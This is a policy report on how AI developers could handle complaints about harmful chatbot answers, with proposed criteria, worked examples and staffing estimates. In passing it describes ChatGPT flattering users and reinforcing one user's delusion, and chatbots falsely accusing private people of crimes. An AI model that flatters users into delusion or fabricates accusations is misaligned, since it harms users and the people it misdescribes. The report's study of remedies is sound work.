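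Skow and colleagues tested unlearning across 174 combinations of language and script. They measured the access that remained by comparing three models:

access left = (*p* after unlearning − *p* never taught) ÷ (*p* before unlearning − *p* never taught)

Here *p* is the probability of the correct answer, and "never taught" refers to a model that had not seen the fact. Suppose *p* for a fact was 0.80 before unlearning, 0.45 afterwards, and 0.10 for a model never taught it. The access left would be (0.45 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 50%. The researchers unlearned facts in one language until the facts had nearly disappeared in that language, then asked about them in the other languages.

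| Unlearning method | Other languages with at least 90% of access removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 71% | 26% |
| SimNPO | 30% | 49% |
| RMU | 18% | 75% |

On average, GradDiff made the correct answers less likely than in a model that had never learned them, so its apparent lead reflects more than forgetting. Unlearning in every language would close more gaps, but it did more damage to facts the model was supposed to keep. Skow and colleagues instead developed a way to choose a few languages where unlearning should spread furthest to the others. It cut the average access left in the remaining languages by 8% to 27% compared with choosing without that guidance.

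People may complain in a different language from the one in which the model learned the falsehood. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught a model facts in English, and by their measure it then answered correctly in English 93% of the time. Unlearning the facts in English reduced that score by 90 points, but unlearning them in German reduced it by only 17, and in Chinese by seven. If a developer responded to a German complaint by unlearning the falsehoods only in German, English speakers might still see most of the false answers.

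Other researchers are more optimistic. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), forgetting often spread at least partly to other languages, and it spread better when the researchers unlearned facts in several languages together. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports that the spread depends on direction, and that unlearning in French may affect English more than unlearning in English affects French. Because developers can't reliably predict the spread, these results suggest that they should test a fix in the languages that people around the complainant use.

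Further training can undo a change, which matters because developers keep training their models. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited several older models and then trained them on ordinary reasoning questions unrelated to the edits. In one of the worst cases, the success rate of 1,000 edits to Llama2 fell from 93% to 50%. The losses averaged about 16% for one model and 40% for two others, and a few of the combinations tested lost nothing.

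When an edit to a model wears off, the original answer does not always return. In one example, researchers edited a model to change its answer about where a man worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after further training its answer was London. A developer that checks only whether the old accusation has returned could therefore miss a new false claim about the same person.

Unlearned facts can return as well. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an earlier study in which training on subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning of business knowledge. The paper attributes such reversals more to similar sentence structure than to a shared topic. So a developer can't rely on keeping a person's name out of later training data, because unrelated sentences of the same form may revive a claim about that person. Xiang and colleagues also recovered 50% of the forgotten knowledge in one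 model and 90% in another without further training, by adjusting the models' internal signals as they ran. Anyone who downloads an open model can do this, though ordinary ChatGPT users can't.

A developer that edited its model after each complaint could gradually make it worse for everyone. Hu and colleagues' model kept 90% of its answers to unrelated Chinese questions after ten edits in Chinese, and 65% after 1,000.

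These experiments used models much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Gemini, and mostly tested invented facts that the researchers had just taught them, so the percentages may not apply to a falsehood in a large commercial model. Developers have not published comparable tests of their own corrections. Editing a model also can't fix an answer that comes from a web page the system fetches, as the Munich summaries did. Still, the experiments justify asking a developer for evidence when it says it has removed a claim from its model.

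### A change for all users in distress

Retraining a model can help people other than the one who complained. In October 2025 OpenAI, working with mental health experts, retrained ChatGPT's default model to recognise signs of delusion, mania or suicidal thoughts and respond more safely. In a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, OpenAI reported that 92% of the new model's answers met its standards, compared with 27% for the August version of GPT-5.

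People can benefit from such a change without complaining. It can protect someone like James, who hid his plan to free ChatGPT from OpenAI and did not know that he was ill. The August model flattered users less than GPT-4o, and OpenAI could have presented it as the answer to Allan Brooks's complaint, but it failed most of the harder test.

By the October figure, 8% of answers were still below standard. That rate should not be applied to everyone who talks to ChatGPT in distress, because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty, set the standards and did the scoring itself. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and psychiatric emergencies to the tests it runs before each release, which is a useful step for later models.

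A change made for all users can do nothing for the person who complained. Brooks wanted OpenAI to protect other people, but he also wanted someone to deal with what had happened to him. Improving the model doesn't compensate him, explain the failure or warn other users that their own discoveries may be delusions. By contrast, the name blocks gave a few people a quick remedy but left the cause in place.

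### Banks and car makers

Some industries already have duties toward people who have not complained. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, requires them to look for the root causes of complaints. They must consider whether those causes affect other products or processes, including ones that nobody has complained about, and correct them where that is reasonable. Its guidance adds that a firm with a recurring problem should consider customers who may have lost out but haven't complained and, if appropriate, give them redress or a proper opportunity to get it. This can mean writing to them before they complain.

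This duty had a hard test after banks sold payment protection insurance to millions of customers, many of whom did not need it or could not have claimed on it. In 2010 the regulator at the time told firms to look for systematic failures in their past sales and consider customers who had not complained. The banks' trade association challenged the measures in court and lost in 2011. Firms eventually paid out about £38 billion. The rule prevented banks from treating each sale as an isolated mistake, but it did not make them find all the victims. Most customers had to make a claim to get their money, and many gave a share of it to claims companies.

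American vehicle recalls leave the manufacturer less discretion. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days. It must then write to owners, usually within 60 days, and repair the defect free of charge, replace the vehicle or refund the price, even for owners who haven't crashed or complained. It must also have a plan to reimburse owners who paid for the repair before the recall.

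Recalls also help people who are not customers, as when a repaired brake protects pedestrians. They are therefore a better model than the financial rules for harmed non-users, whom a developer can't find through an account. Correcting a chatbot's tendency to falsely accuse people of crimes protects people whose names the developer does not know.

Manufacturers can now carry out some recalls by software update, which raises the same question about whether the fix works. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and controls to its Autopilot driving system through an update sent over the internet. In April 2024 the regulator began reviewing whether the update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing. No regulator routinely checks whether a fix has worked after a chatbot defames someone or gives dangerous advice.

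Some of these duties would be harder for an AI developer than for a bank. A bank has records of whom it sold a policy to, while a developer would have to search private conversations to find the people its chatbot has accused. A less intrusive approach is to ask the model about a sample of people, measure how often its answers are wrong, and warn users only when the developer already has good reason to think a particular answer reached them.

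### A worked test of reach

Suppose a chatbot sometimes tells people that a nurse in Bergen is a convicted fraudster. Before choosing a fix, the developer tests one version that filters her name and another retrained to say when it knows nothing about a private person. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

The developer first asks the model the nurse's exact question 100 times. It then asks 200 reworded questions in Norwegian and English, some of which describe her by her workplace without naming her. To cover other people in the same position, it asks 500 questions about private people who rarely appear online. It repeats the reworded questions on its next model, once with no fix, once with the filter still in place, and once after the same kind of retraining. Finally, it asks 100 questions about people who share her name and people with real convictions, to check whether the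 fix has damaged those answers.

| Test | No fix | Name filter | Retrained behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question: false accusations in 100 answers | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Reworded questions: false accusations in 200 answers | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Other private people: false accusations in 500 answers | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Next model, reworded questions: false accusations in 200 answers | 30 | 8 | 14 |
| Damage check: correct answers out of 100 | 95 | 48 | 88 |

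For each row except the damage check, the developer can calculate the share of failures that the fix removed:

reach = 1 − (failures with the fix ÷ failures without it)

On the exact question, the filter removes 100% of the false accusations and retraining removes 95%, so a developer that tested only that question would choose the filter. On reworded questions, the filter removes 75% and retraining removes 90%. The filter removes none of the false accusations about other people, while retraining removes 80%. The filter does better on the next model, at 73% against 53%, because it sits outside the model, while retraining has to work again on each new one. But the filter also blocks about half of the correct answers in the damage check.

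With these results, the developer could protect the nurse immediately with a filter that blocks only answers linking her to fraud. It could then retrain the model for everyone else and remove the filter once the reworded questions stopped producing the accusation. If it could make only one fix, the choice would depend on how many other people the model accuses and how widely the story about the nurse has already spread.

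The number of repetitions matters because the model's answers vary. If the false answer appears 20% of the time, a support worker who asks once has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It takes 14 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04. Even 100 answers without a failure don't prove that the fault is gone. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent attempts produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, or 3% for 100 attempts.

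For other kinds of harm, the developer has to decide who else is in the complainant's position. After a complaint about a schedule for reducing epilepsy medicine, it should test the model on other medicines that are dangerous to stop suddenly. After a complaint like Brooks's, it needs to test conversations of hundreds of messages, because a single question would not reproduce the problem. The complainant can suggest how neighbours or employers are likely to word their questions.

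The developer should keep the questions and run them again before it releases each new model. The file of questions would contain false accusations against named people, so few employees should have access to it. The nurse should also be able to have her entry deleted, but the developer should first explain that it would then stop checking whether the accusation had come back.

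## Criteria for handling complaints

The nurse in Bergen could get a working fix and still have good reason to feel badly treated, because the developer might take six months, refuse to explain what it changed, or act only after a newspaper called. This section proposes four criteria (timeliness, transparency, consistency and reach) that cover those failures as well as the fix. Outsiders can check each one with published figures. No regulator or standards body has adopted the criteria as a set, and the thresholds are judgements.

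| Criterion | A company meets it when | Figures to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | The harmful output stops before a deadline that depends on how fast the harm grows | Median and 90th-percentile time from the complaint until the output stops |
| Transparency | The complainant gets a decision with reasons and an account of what the company changed and did not change | Share of decisions that contain all of this; totals for complaints received, refused and fixed |
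| Consistency | Complaints of equal severity get equal treatment, whatever the complainant's audience | Difference in fix rates between public and private complaints of equal severity; results when a second reviewer decides a sample again without knowing who complained |
| Reach | The fix also corrects cases like the complainant's | Share of such cases that the fix corrects |

### Timeliness

The time taken to resolve a complaint should run from its arrival, by any route, until the developer's tests no longer produce the harmful output. If the output returns, the developer should reopen the case. A reply should not count as a resolution, because a response often changes nothing. About half of the incidents that Xiao and colleagues studied drew a public statement from those responsible, but only 4% led to the end of a product or feature.

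How quickly a platform appears to remove content depends heavily on when it starts counting. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 500,000 removals of illegal content that five platforms reported to an EU database for 2024. It estimated that the content had stayed online for an average of six days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook and 286 on YouTube. Yet most platforms report a median reaction time of under 24 hours, because they count from when someone notifies them. Much of the delay probably comes before any complaint. A developer could therefore also publish how long an output had been appearing before anyone reported it, if its records go back far enough.

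Delay also does more damage in some cases than in others. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled harmful posts that provoke more harmful posts:

share of harm prevented = (*n* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

Here *n* is the average number of further harmful posts that each post would directly provoke, and *m* is the number it provokes before the platform removes it. If *n* is 0.8 and *m* is 0.4, removal prevents 67% of the harmful posts. If *n* is 0.2 and *m* is 0.1, it prevents 11%. Schneider and Rizoiu applied the model to tweets from 2022 and estimated that removal within 24 hours would prevent about 29% of the harm under the hashtag #climatescam and 13% under #americafirst. A single deadline for all content would therefore prevent a much larger share of the harm from some kinds of content than from others.

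A chatbot's answer seldom provokes other answers, so the harm grows mainly with the number of people who ask. A developer can estimate a deadline from that number:

deadline in days = further exposures the company will tolerate ÷ exposures per day

A company can set its deadline for acting on a complaint by dividing the number of further exposures it will tolerate by the number that occur each day. Suppose three people a day ask an AI about a shopkeeper, and a fifth of the answers call him a thief. That is 0.6 exposures a day, so a company willing to tolerate three more has five days to act. If 50 people a day receive dangerous advice about a medicine and the company will tolerate only one more, it has about half an hour, so it should block the answer before investigating.

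Developers will often lack good figures, so they also need default deadlines. A reasonable start would be 24 hours for sexual images and for advice that could kill or seriously injure someone, seven days for false accusations of serious wrongdoing, and 30 days for other errors. Germany's former law on illegal posts allowed 24 hours for obvious cases and seven days for the rest. American law allows 48 hours for intimate images, but in a simulation by Truong and colleagues, even removal after an average of one day reduced the number of people reached by only about 60%, compared with 95% or more for removal within nine hours. The simulation used a network of about 10,000 Twitter accounts, so those percentages may not hold for other services.

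The 90th percentile is the time within which a company has fixed nine out of ten cases. A company can have a good median even if nobody is working on its hard cases, so the 90th percentile matters too. It has to include unfinished cases. If a company receives 100 valid complaints in March, fixes 80 within a day and still has 20 open at the end of May, its 90th percentile is more than 60 days. Counting only closed cases would put it at a day or less.

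Allan Brooks's complaint is a hard case for this clock. By the time he wrote to OpenAI's support team, he had come to doubt what ChatGPT had told him, so there was no answer left to stop in his own conversation, and a clock that covered only his account would have read zero. When harm comes from a pattern of behaviour, the clock should run until the pattern stops appearing in tests of long conversations, which may take months. The company can publish those cases separately so that they don't distort the figures for single false statements.

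### Transparency

A decision should state what the company found, why it reached that conclusion, what it changed and did not change, and how to challenge the decision. The experiments on procedural justice are the main evidence for including reasons.

In a decision on a complaint, companies are most likely to leave out what did not change. When OpenAI blocked Brian Hood's name in ChatGPT, the block did not cover products that other companies had built on the same models. With a decision that mentioned this, he would have known where else to check.

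OHCHR's *Improving accountability and access to remedy for victims* (2020), the UN human rights office's guidance on complaint systems outside the state, recommends letting both sides check and respond to the relevant information before a decision is made. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give each request to remove an intimate image a report number and send status updates. AI companies don't always track complaints, even internally. Hollanek and colleagues quote Shane Jones, a whistleblower and former AI engineering lead at Microsoft, who said he knew of no system there for tracking a reported AI problem from the first report to its resolution.

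An outside auditor could measure transparency by reading a random sample of decisions and counting how many contain all four parts. The company should also publish the totals already suggested for developers, and OHCHR's guidance would add the types of complaint, the grounds for refusal and complainants' satisfaction.

Sometimes nobody at the company knows why the model invented a story. A support worker who has to give a reason may then offer a plausible guess, such as bad training data. In an honest decision, the company says that the cause is unknown and gives the results of the tests before and after the fix. This is less satisfying, but the complainant can check it.

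### Consistency

A company treats complaints consistently if it would have made the same decision, at the same speed, for someone with no followers, lawyer or journalist. The airline studies and the accounts that Meta restored after questions from the BBC are the main reasons to doubt that companies do this unless someone checks. Comparing the overall fix rates for publicised and unpublicised complaints isn't an adequate check, because people may be more likely to publicise serious harm. The figures below are invented.

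| Severity | Public complaints fixed | Private complaints fixed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 72 of 80 (90%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 10 points |
| Minor | 10 of 20 (50%) | 720 of 1,800 (40%) | 10 points |
| All | 82 of 100 (82%) | 880 of 2,000 (44%) | 38 points |

Ten points of the 38-point gap come from the company favouring public complaints, and the other 28 arise because most public complaints are severe. The people who grade severity must not know how a complaint arrived, since the company could otherwise hide favouritism by grading every public complaint as severe. The company should publish counts as well as percentages, because a ten-point difference among 80 complaints may be partly due to chance.

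The definition of "public" should be broad enough to include complaints that reach the company through its press office, an executive, a politician or a lawyer, as well as posts that many people have seen.

In the blind check, staff take a random sample of decided cases and remove the complainant's name, photo and follower count, along with any sign of how the complaint arrived. A second reviewer then decides each case again. Two careful people will disagree about some cases anyway, so the direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. If the second reviewer would have given the complainant less in 30 of 200 public complaints but only 10 of 200 private ones, the original reviewers were probably more generous to people with an audience.

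It is harder to say what consistency requires when the victim is famous. If a chatbot falsely says that a candidate has withdrawn from an election, thousands of people may ask about the candidate that week. The harm is greater than it would be for a private person, and the company should act faster. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), a study of Facebook, makes the related point that late removals do more total harm for public posts than in small groups or private messages, because public posts have larger audiences. Severity should therefore take into account how many people received the false answer, but not how many follow the complainant, so a famous person whom a chatbot has misdescribed to two users should wait in the same queue as anyone else.

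### Reach

The measure is the previous section's test of reach, which should be required mainly because of the model edits that failed on reworded questions. A developer should publish the median for a random sample of accepted complaints, with separate figures for reworded questions, other people and its next model.

A complaint system can also fail to help other people affected by the same error if nobody compares the complaints. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined how a municipality would handle complaints about an algorithm. Staff pass each one to the caseworker responsible for the complainant's file, and according to the algorithm's impact assessment, nobody tracked error rates. The researchers concluded that the municipality might handle complaints one at a time without noticing a systematic error, and the developers would then not know that the model needed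 correcting.

The American law on intimate images requires platforms to remove known identical copies of a reported image as well as the image itself, which is a minimal standard for how far a fix should extend. The FTC also encourages platforms to share hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the removed files with other services, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. But an image generator that receives the same request again will produce a slightly different picture with a different fingerprint. To extend a fix to those pictures, the developer has to change what the generator will make.

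The hardest part of measuring reach is deciding which cases are alike. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman with severe heart failure to drink plenty of water, although her doctor has told her to limit fluids. Extending the fix to everyone who asks about water would give most of them worse advice. The similar cases are those in which someone mentions heart failure or another condition that makes extra fluid dangerous. Someone with medical training has to decide which cases qualify before the developer runs the test.

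### Access and independence

A company could score well on all four measures by making it hard to complain. If its complaint form required an account, its figures would exclude all harmed non-users, and its median time and fix rate might even improve. The scores are therefore meaningful only if non-users can complain too, which outsiders can test by submitting trial complaints without an account.

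Digital Watch reports that the FTC wants platforms to make the removal process easy for people without an account, so there is precedent for requiring this. But people also have to find the right channel. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that many AI researchers did not know about the options, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Members of the public would probably have even more trouble finding them. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, which may deter people who are afraid of whoever made images of them.

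Complaint handling also needs an independent reviewer, because the four criteria do not test whether the company is right to refuse a complaint. A developer could reject nearly every complaint about its model and still satisfy consistency and transparency, as long as it replied promptly and politely and treated famous and unknown people alike. Its figures for time and reach would cover only the few complaints it accepted. The obvious remedy is to have outsiders review a random sample of refusals and publish how many they would reverse.

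People who build a product are poor judges of complaints about it. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study of AI companion users, one participant described a lead developer who answered complaints in user forums by suggesting that the users had caused the problem themselves. The participant also said the company deleted negative posts. This is one person's account, but any company has an incentive to dismiss complaints. In their toolkit for complying with the EU's AI Act, Hollanek and colleagues suggest that the development team appoint a complaint oversight officer. That would give someone clear responsibility, but an officer chosen by the team may find it hard to rule against the team.

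According to OHCHR, a company's own system is well placed to deliver a remedy but may lack the independence that people need to trust it, while an outside body may be independent but can offer fewer remedies. A developer can combine the two approaches by first sending complaints to an internal reviewer who does not report to the product team and has the authority to order a fix. Anyone whose complaint is rejected could then take it to an outside body.

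### The UN's eight criteria

The best-known standard for complaint systems outside the courts is Principle 31 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Its eight criteria grew out of five pilot projects, described in the UN Human Rights Council's *Piloting principles for effective company stakeholders grievance mechanisms* (2011). *Access to remedy and the technology sector*, a paper from B-Tech, the UN's project on technology companies, recommends the criteria as a framework for that sector. Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 31* reproduces the principle's text and official commentary.

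| Principle 31 | Closest part of this proposal | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Independent reviewer | Principle 31 also covers trust more broadly |
| Accessible | Access for non-users | Principle 31 adds language, literacy, cost and fear of reprisal |
| Predictable | Timeliness | Principle 31 wants a time frame for each stage, without linking it to the growth of harm |
| Equitable | Transparency, in part | Principle 31 adds access to advice and expertise |
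| Transparent | Transparency | Little |
| Rights-compatible | None | Principle 31 covers whether the remedy itself is adequate |
| A source of continuous learning | Reach | Principle 31 looks for lessons, while reach measures whether the system changed |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | None | Principle 31 adds consultation on how the complaint system works |

Principle 31 does not list consistency as a separate criterion, although OHCHR says that companies should apply their rules on who may complain "consistently and fairly". The omission matters more for AI developers than for many other businesses, because a false answer about a well-known person can become news within hours while thousands of similar complaints stay private.

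The UN list is better on remedies than the four criteria, which a developer could fully meet without ever paying anyone, even a person who lost a job. A formula can't set the right amount for each harm, so an outside body or a court should decide it. But the company's published totals should show how many people asked for money and how many got it.

The four criteria are easier to check from outside than those in Principle 31. In 2020, nine years after the UN endorsed the principles, OHCHR interviewed more than 100 people who used, ran or studied complaint systems outside the state. It found that few of these systems were working as the principles intended, and that the remedies they offered were usually partial at best. One reason may be that a company can call its procedure predictable or equitable without producing a number that anyone could dispute. The four criteria are best used to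 test whether a system built on Principle 31 is working.

### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose that Ruth, a childminder in Leeds, has never used a particular chatbot. At 10 a.m. on a Monday, a parent cancels a child's place and sends her a screenshot of the chatbot's false statement that she lost her registration for leaving a toddler locked in a car. Ruth and all the numbers in this example are invented.

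Ruth finds a form she can use without an account. It requires the screenshot, a sentence about what is false, and an email address, and has optional boxes for the date, the app and the country. Longpre and colleagues report that developers need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, but that most reporting systems collect only the model's name. Ruth can't know the version, but the developer can work it out from the date and the app. When she submits the form, she gets a report number.

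A reviewer outside the product team grades the complaint from a copy in which "Person A" replaces Ruth's name. A false accusation of a crime has a default deadline of seven days. Staff count the questions about Ruth in the developer's records, without reading the conversations, and find that about one person a day asks about her. The developer asks the question from the screenshot 100 times and gets the accusation in 22 answers. At that rate, one or two more people would read it in a week, so the reviewer keeps the seven-day deadline.

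By 10 a.m. on Tuesday, the developer has added a filter that blocks answers linking Ruth to the accusation. The developer then asks the original question another 100 times and finds nothing wrong. A company that wanted to report a short handling time could stop counting here, at 24 hours.

On Wednesday the reviewer sends Ruth the draft findings. She replies that parents seldom know her surname and usually ask about her business, Little Larks. The developer tries 100 questions of that kind, and 18 of the answers contain the accusation. It widens the filter, and by 10 a.m. on Friday it has asked 300 reworded questions without getting a false accusation. The recorded time is 96 hours. Letting Ruth comment before the decision made that time longer but led to a better fix.

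Ruth receives the decision the following Monday. The chatbot had found an accurate news report on the web about a childminder in Hull with the same surname, and the model had treated the two women as one person. The developer explains the filter and says it doesn't cover other companies' products built on the same model. It has sent a correction to the users who read the accusation but won't tell Ruth who they are. It refuses to pay the £2,700 she requested for lost fees, saying the parent might have cancelled anyway, and explains how she can take the refusal to an outside body.

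The filter protects only Ruth. To protect others, the developer changes the search step so that the chatbot checks the town and the business name before it connects a person with a news report. Before the change, the developer asked the chatbot 500 questions about people who share a name with someone in the news, and 40 of the answers contained a false accusation. After the change, eight do, so the reach among other people is 1 − 8 ÷ 40, or 80%.

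Some months later, an auditor draws Ruth's complaint in the random sample. The second reviewer, who doesn't know who she is, agrees with the fix but would have paid her, because the parent's message mentioned the accusation. The auditor also finds a radio presenter who faced a similar accusation that month, complained through the press office, and got a fix in 30 hours and a payment. One pair of cases proves little, but if the year's figures show the same difference, the developer is handling complaints inconsistently, which its good results for time and reach would not reveal.

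### Where the criteria conflict

**Speed and accuracy.** A short deadline leaves less time to check whether a complaint is true. Truong and colleagues explain that in 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down a law requiring platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours, partly because the deadline left them no time to wait for a judge. They suggest that platforms remove obviously illegal content at once and make doubtful content less visible while they assess it.

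A developer can do something similar by blocking the disputed claim for a few days while it checks. This may suppress a true statement, such as a warning about a builder who really has a conviction for fraud. Let *p* be the chance that the complaint is justified, *L* the harm of leaving a false claim up for those days, and *B* the harm of blocking a true one. A temporary block is worthwhile if:

*p* > *B* ÷ (*L* + *B*)

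If leaving a false accusation up is five times as bad as blocking a true one, the developer should block the accusation when the complaint has more than a one-in-six chance of being right. For a politician in the week before an election, blocking a true accusation may be worse than leaving a false one up, so the developer should keep the answer and link to the evidence on both sides. Blocks should expire automatically so that an unchecked complaint doesn't lead to a permanent deletion.

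**Reasons and privacy.** The decision on Ruth's complaint would be more convincing if she could read the conversations in which the chatbot accused her, but to protect the parents' privacy the reviewer can quote only the chatbot's sentences about her. Explaining a decision while protecting privacy is harder when it matters who was asking, for example if a woman suspects that a violent former partner has been using the chatbot to find out where she lives. In that case, the company should keep the records and help her ask the police or a court to obtain them.

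Published totals can reveal who complained. The commentary on Principle 31 recommends publishing statistics and case studies but also protecting individuals' identities where necessary. A table that lists one complaint about a false murder accusation in a small country could let neighbours identify the complainant. The company can merge small categories or withhold any count below ten, though this would hide some rare and serious harms from researchers. An outside auditor should still see the full figures.

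**Consistency and urgent need.** A company can treat like cases alike and still answer urgent complaints first. Someone whose child is following a chatbot's instructions for self-harm should go ahead of someone whose job title the chatbot got wrong, because the danger is a relevant difference between the cases. But the company often learns of the danger from the complainant's own words, and people who write fluently in the company's language will describe their need more persuasively. To reduce this advantage, the complaint form can ask everyone the same short questions, such as whether anyone is in physical danger now.

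When a journalist brings a company an urgent case, the company shouldn't delay the fix to keep its figures for public and private complaints even. It should search its queue for private complaints about the same kind of harm and treat them just as quickly. This also helps people whose complaints get no press coverage, and it would close the gap by improving how the company handles private complaints.

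### Whether companies would game the measures

Companies that publish these figures will have reason to manipulate them. They could class complaints as "feedback" so that they aren't timed, close difficult cases as impossible to reproduce, or choose test questions they know the fix can handle. Truong and colleagues left X out of their audit because of suspicious patterns in the data it reported. Even honest disclosure can achieve little. Xiao and colleagues give the example of New York City's law on AI in hiring, which requires employers to publish audit results but not to correct the problems found.

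Some gaming of these measures can be prevented. The auditor should sample from every message the company receives, including reports through the thumbs-down button. Someone outside the team that made the fix should write the test questions and keep them secret until the fix is ready. Gaming one measure can also hurt a developer's score on another. If a developer rushes out crude filters, it will improve its times but do badly on reach. If it refuses difficult complaints, outside reviewers will overturn more of its refusals.

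A regulator should be careful about tying fines directly to companies' complaint-handling figures. The FTC can seek $53,088 for each violation of the intimate images law, but there is little legitimate reason to keep that material online. A similar fine for every late decision about a disputed fact would push companies to delete true statements. Penalising false reporting and refusal to admit auditors would be more sensible. Determined companies would still find ways to make their figures look better than their performance, but critics would at least have specific claims to check.

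### Whether giving reasons admits liability

Company lawyers may object that a written explanation could be used as evidence in a lawsuit, as the support worker's email to Brooks may be. But when a developer admits that its chatbot made a false statement, it usually confirms only what the complainant's screenshot already proves. Proving that a statement was false also isn't enough to establish liability, as Mark Walters found when he lost his case against OpenAI.

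Failing to respond to a complaint also carries legal risks, since the complaint puts the company on notice, as Robby Starbuck argues in his suits. The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They let a court presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. The rules cover injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not damage to reputation.

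A company can also report its tests and changes in the decision without discussing negligence, and put any payment in a separate settlement offer, which American federal courts generally don't admit as proof of liability. In England and Wales, under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology or offer of redress is not by itself an admission of negligence. Legislators elsewhere could extend that protection to explanations companies give when handling complaints, as long as complainants can still use the underlying test results.

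Under OHCHR's guidance, nobody should have to give up other routes to a remedy in order to complain, so companies should not give full reasons only to people who promise not to sue. This condition would also discourage complaints from people with serious injuries, who have the most to lose by giving up the right to sue and whose reports the company most needs.

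## Handling complaints at the scale of a large chatbot

In the invented example, Ruth's complaint took a week and involved several people. More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so a company with that many users might have to do similar work thousands of times a week. Whether it could manage that depends on how many people complain, how long each case takes, and how much of the work software can safely do.

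### How many reviewers it would take

The numbers in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose 10,000 people complain each week and a reviewer spends 45 minutes on each case:

10,000 × 45 minutes = 7,500 hours

7,500 hours ÷ 35 hours a week ≈ 214 reviewers

This assumes that reviewers spend every paid hour on cases. With holidays, training and breaks from disturbing material, they might average 25 hours a week on cases, so the company would need 300 of them. At $100,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost $30 million, or about three cents a year for each weekly user. Character.AI, a much smaller company, spent nearly twice that total on computing in the months before its bankruptcy.

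The number of complaints is the weakest assumption. Ten thousand a week is one for every 90,000 users. If one user in 10,000 complained each week, the company would receive 90,000 complaints a week and need about 1,930 reviewers, assuming 35 hours a week each, as before. A form that people can find and trust would probably attract more complaints than a hidden one.

The company can reduce the work by sorting complaints, grouping those about the same fault, and settling clear cases early.

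| Type of work | Complaints | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting every complaint | 10,000 | 3 | 500 |
| Fault that staff are already investigating | 4,000 | 15 | 1,000 |
| Clear enough to settle at once | 3,000 | 10 | 500 |
| Severe or complicated | 500 | 180 | 1,500 |
| Everything else | 2,500 | 45 | 1,875 |
| Total | | | 5,375 |

This takes 154 reviewers instead of 214, even though severe cases get four times as long as before. But the company also has to catch its own mistakes. If second reviewers spend 45 minutes on each of 500 randomly chosen decisions and 1,000 appeals, the total rises to 6,500 hours, or 186 reviewers, which uses up about half of the saving.

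Sorting complaints goes wrong when one that needs three hours of staff time gets ten minutes. OpenAI's support team, for example, treated Allan Brooks's report of a three-week delusion as a question about settings. Ranking complaints strictly by urgency can also leave minor ones unread for months because more urgent ones keep arriving, so each group of complaints needs its own staff and deadline.

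Grouping complaints helps the company see that a fault is widespread, but people who report the same fault may have suffered different losses. One person may want a correction while another has lost a job. Two complaints that look identical may concern different women with the same surname. The 15 minutes in the table are for checking these details.

A company can settle a complaint before anyone has tested the chatbot. Air Canada offered Jake Moffatt a coupon, and a customer who accepted one might never learn whether the chatbot was still giving the same wrong answer. The company can settle at once, but it should keep the fault report open until the chatbot passes its tests.

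Staffing for an average week is not enough. Suppose a company normally receives 10,000 complaints a week and can handle 11,000. If a bad update brings in 15,000, the company ends that week with 4,000 unfinished cases and needs four more normal weeks to clear them. An update like OpenAI's in April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter users, could cause such a surge. The company could train staff from other departments in advance to help sort complaints.

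Deadlines of 24 hours require reviewers at night and at weekends. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes nearly five people, since a week has 168 hours. Doing so in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 115, so covering every language could add almost as many reviewers as the sorting and checking saved. Machine translation would reduce the number, although a reviewer deciding whether a phrase is an accusation or a joke may still need a fluent speaker's help.

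Testing how widely each fix works takes few resources by comparison. If the company asked its model 1,000 test questions for each of 3,000 distinct faults, it would generate three million answers a week, or one for every 300 weekly users. Software could grade most of them and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

### What OpenAI's capacity appears to be

OpenAI seems to have had far fewer people than this reviewing disturbing conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that had to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up. OpenAI has said that it sends conversations in which users plan to harm others to "a small team", which can ban accounts and may refer imminent threats to the police. Both descriptions concern monitoring rather than complaints, but complaints about dangerous conversations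 need reviewers with similar skills.

An OpenAI job advertisement describes a round-the-clock operation whose analysts handle user reports, support tickets and urgent cases. Such staffing would make a 24-hour deadline possible for the worst cases, though the advertisement doesn't show how many complaints each analyst handles.

OpenAI built an internal tool that sorts "millions of tickets" into themes and uses GPT-5 to summarise them, so that staff can ask what is driving support requests in a given quarter. The company could use the same method to find complaints that resemble Brooks's. Most of the tickets probably concern billing, passwords and similar matters, so their total doesn't show how many people report harm.

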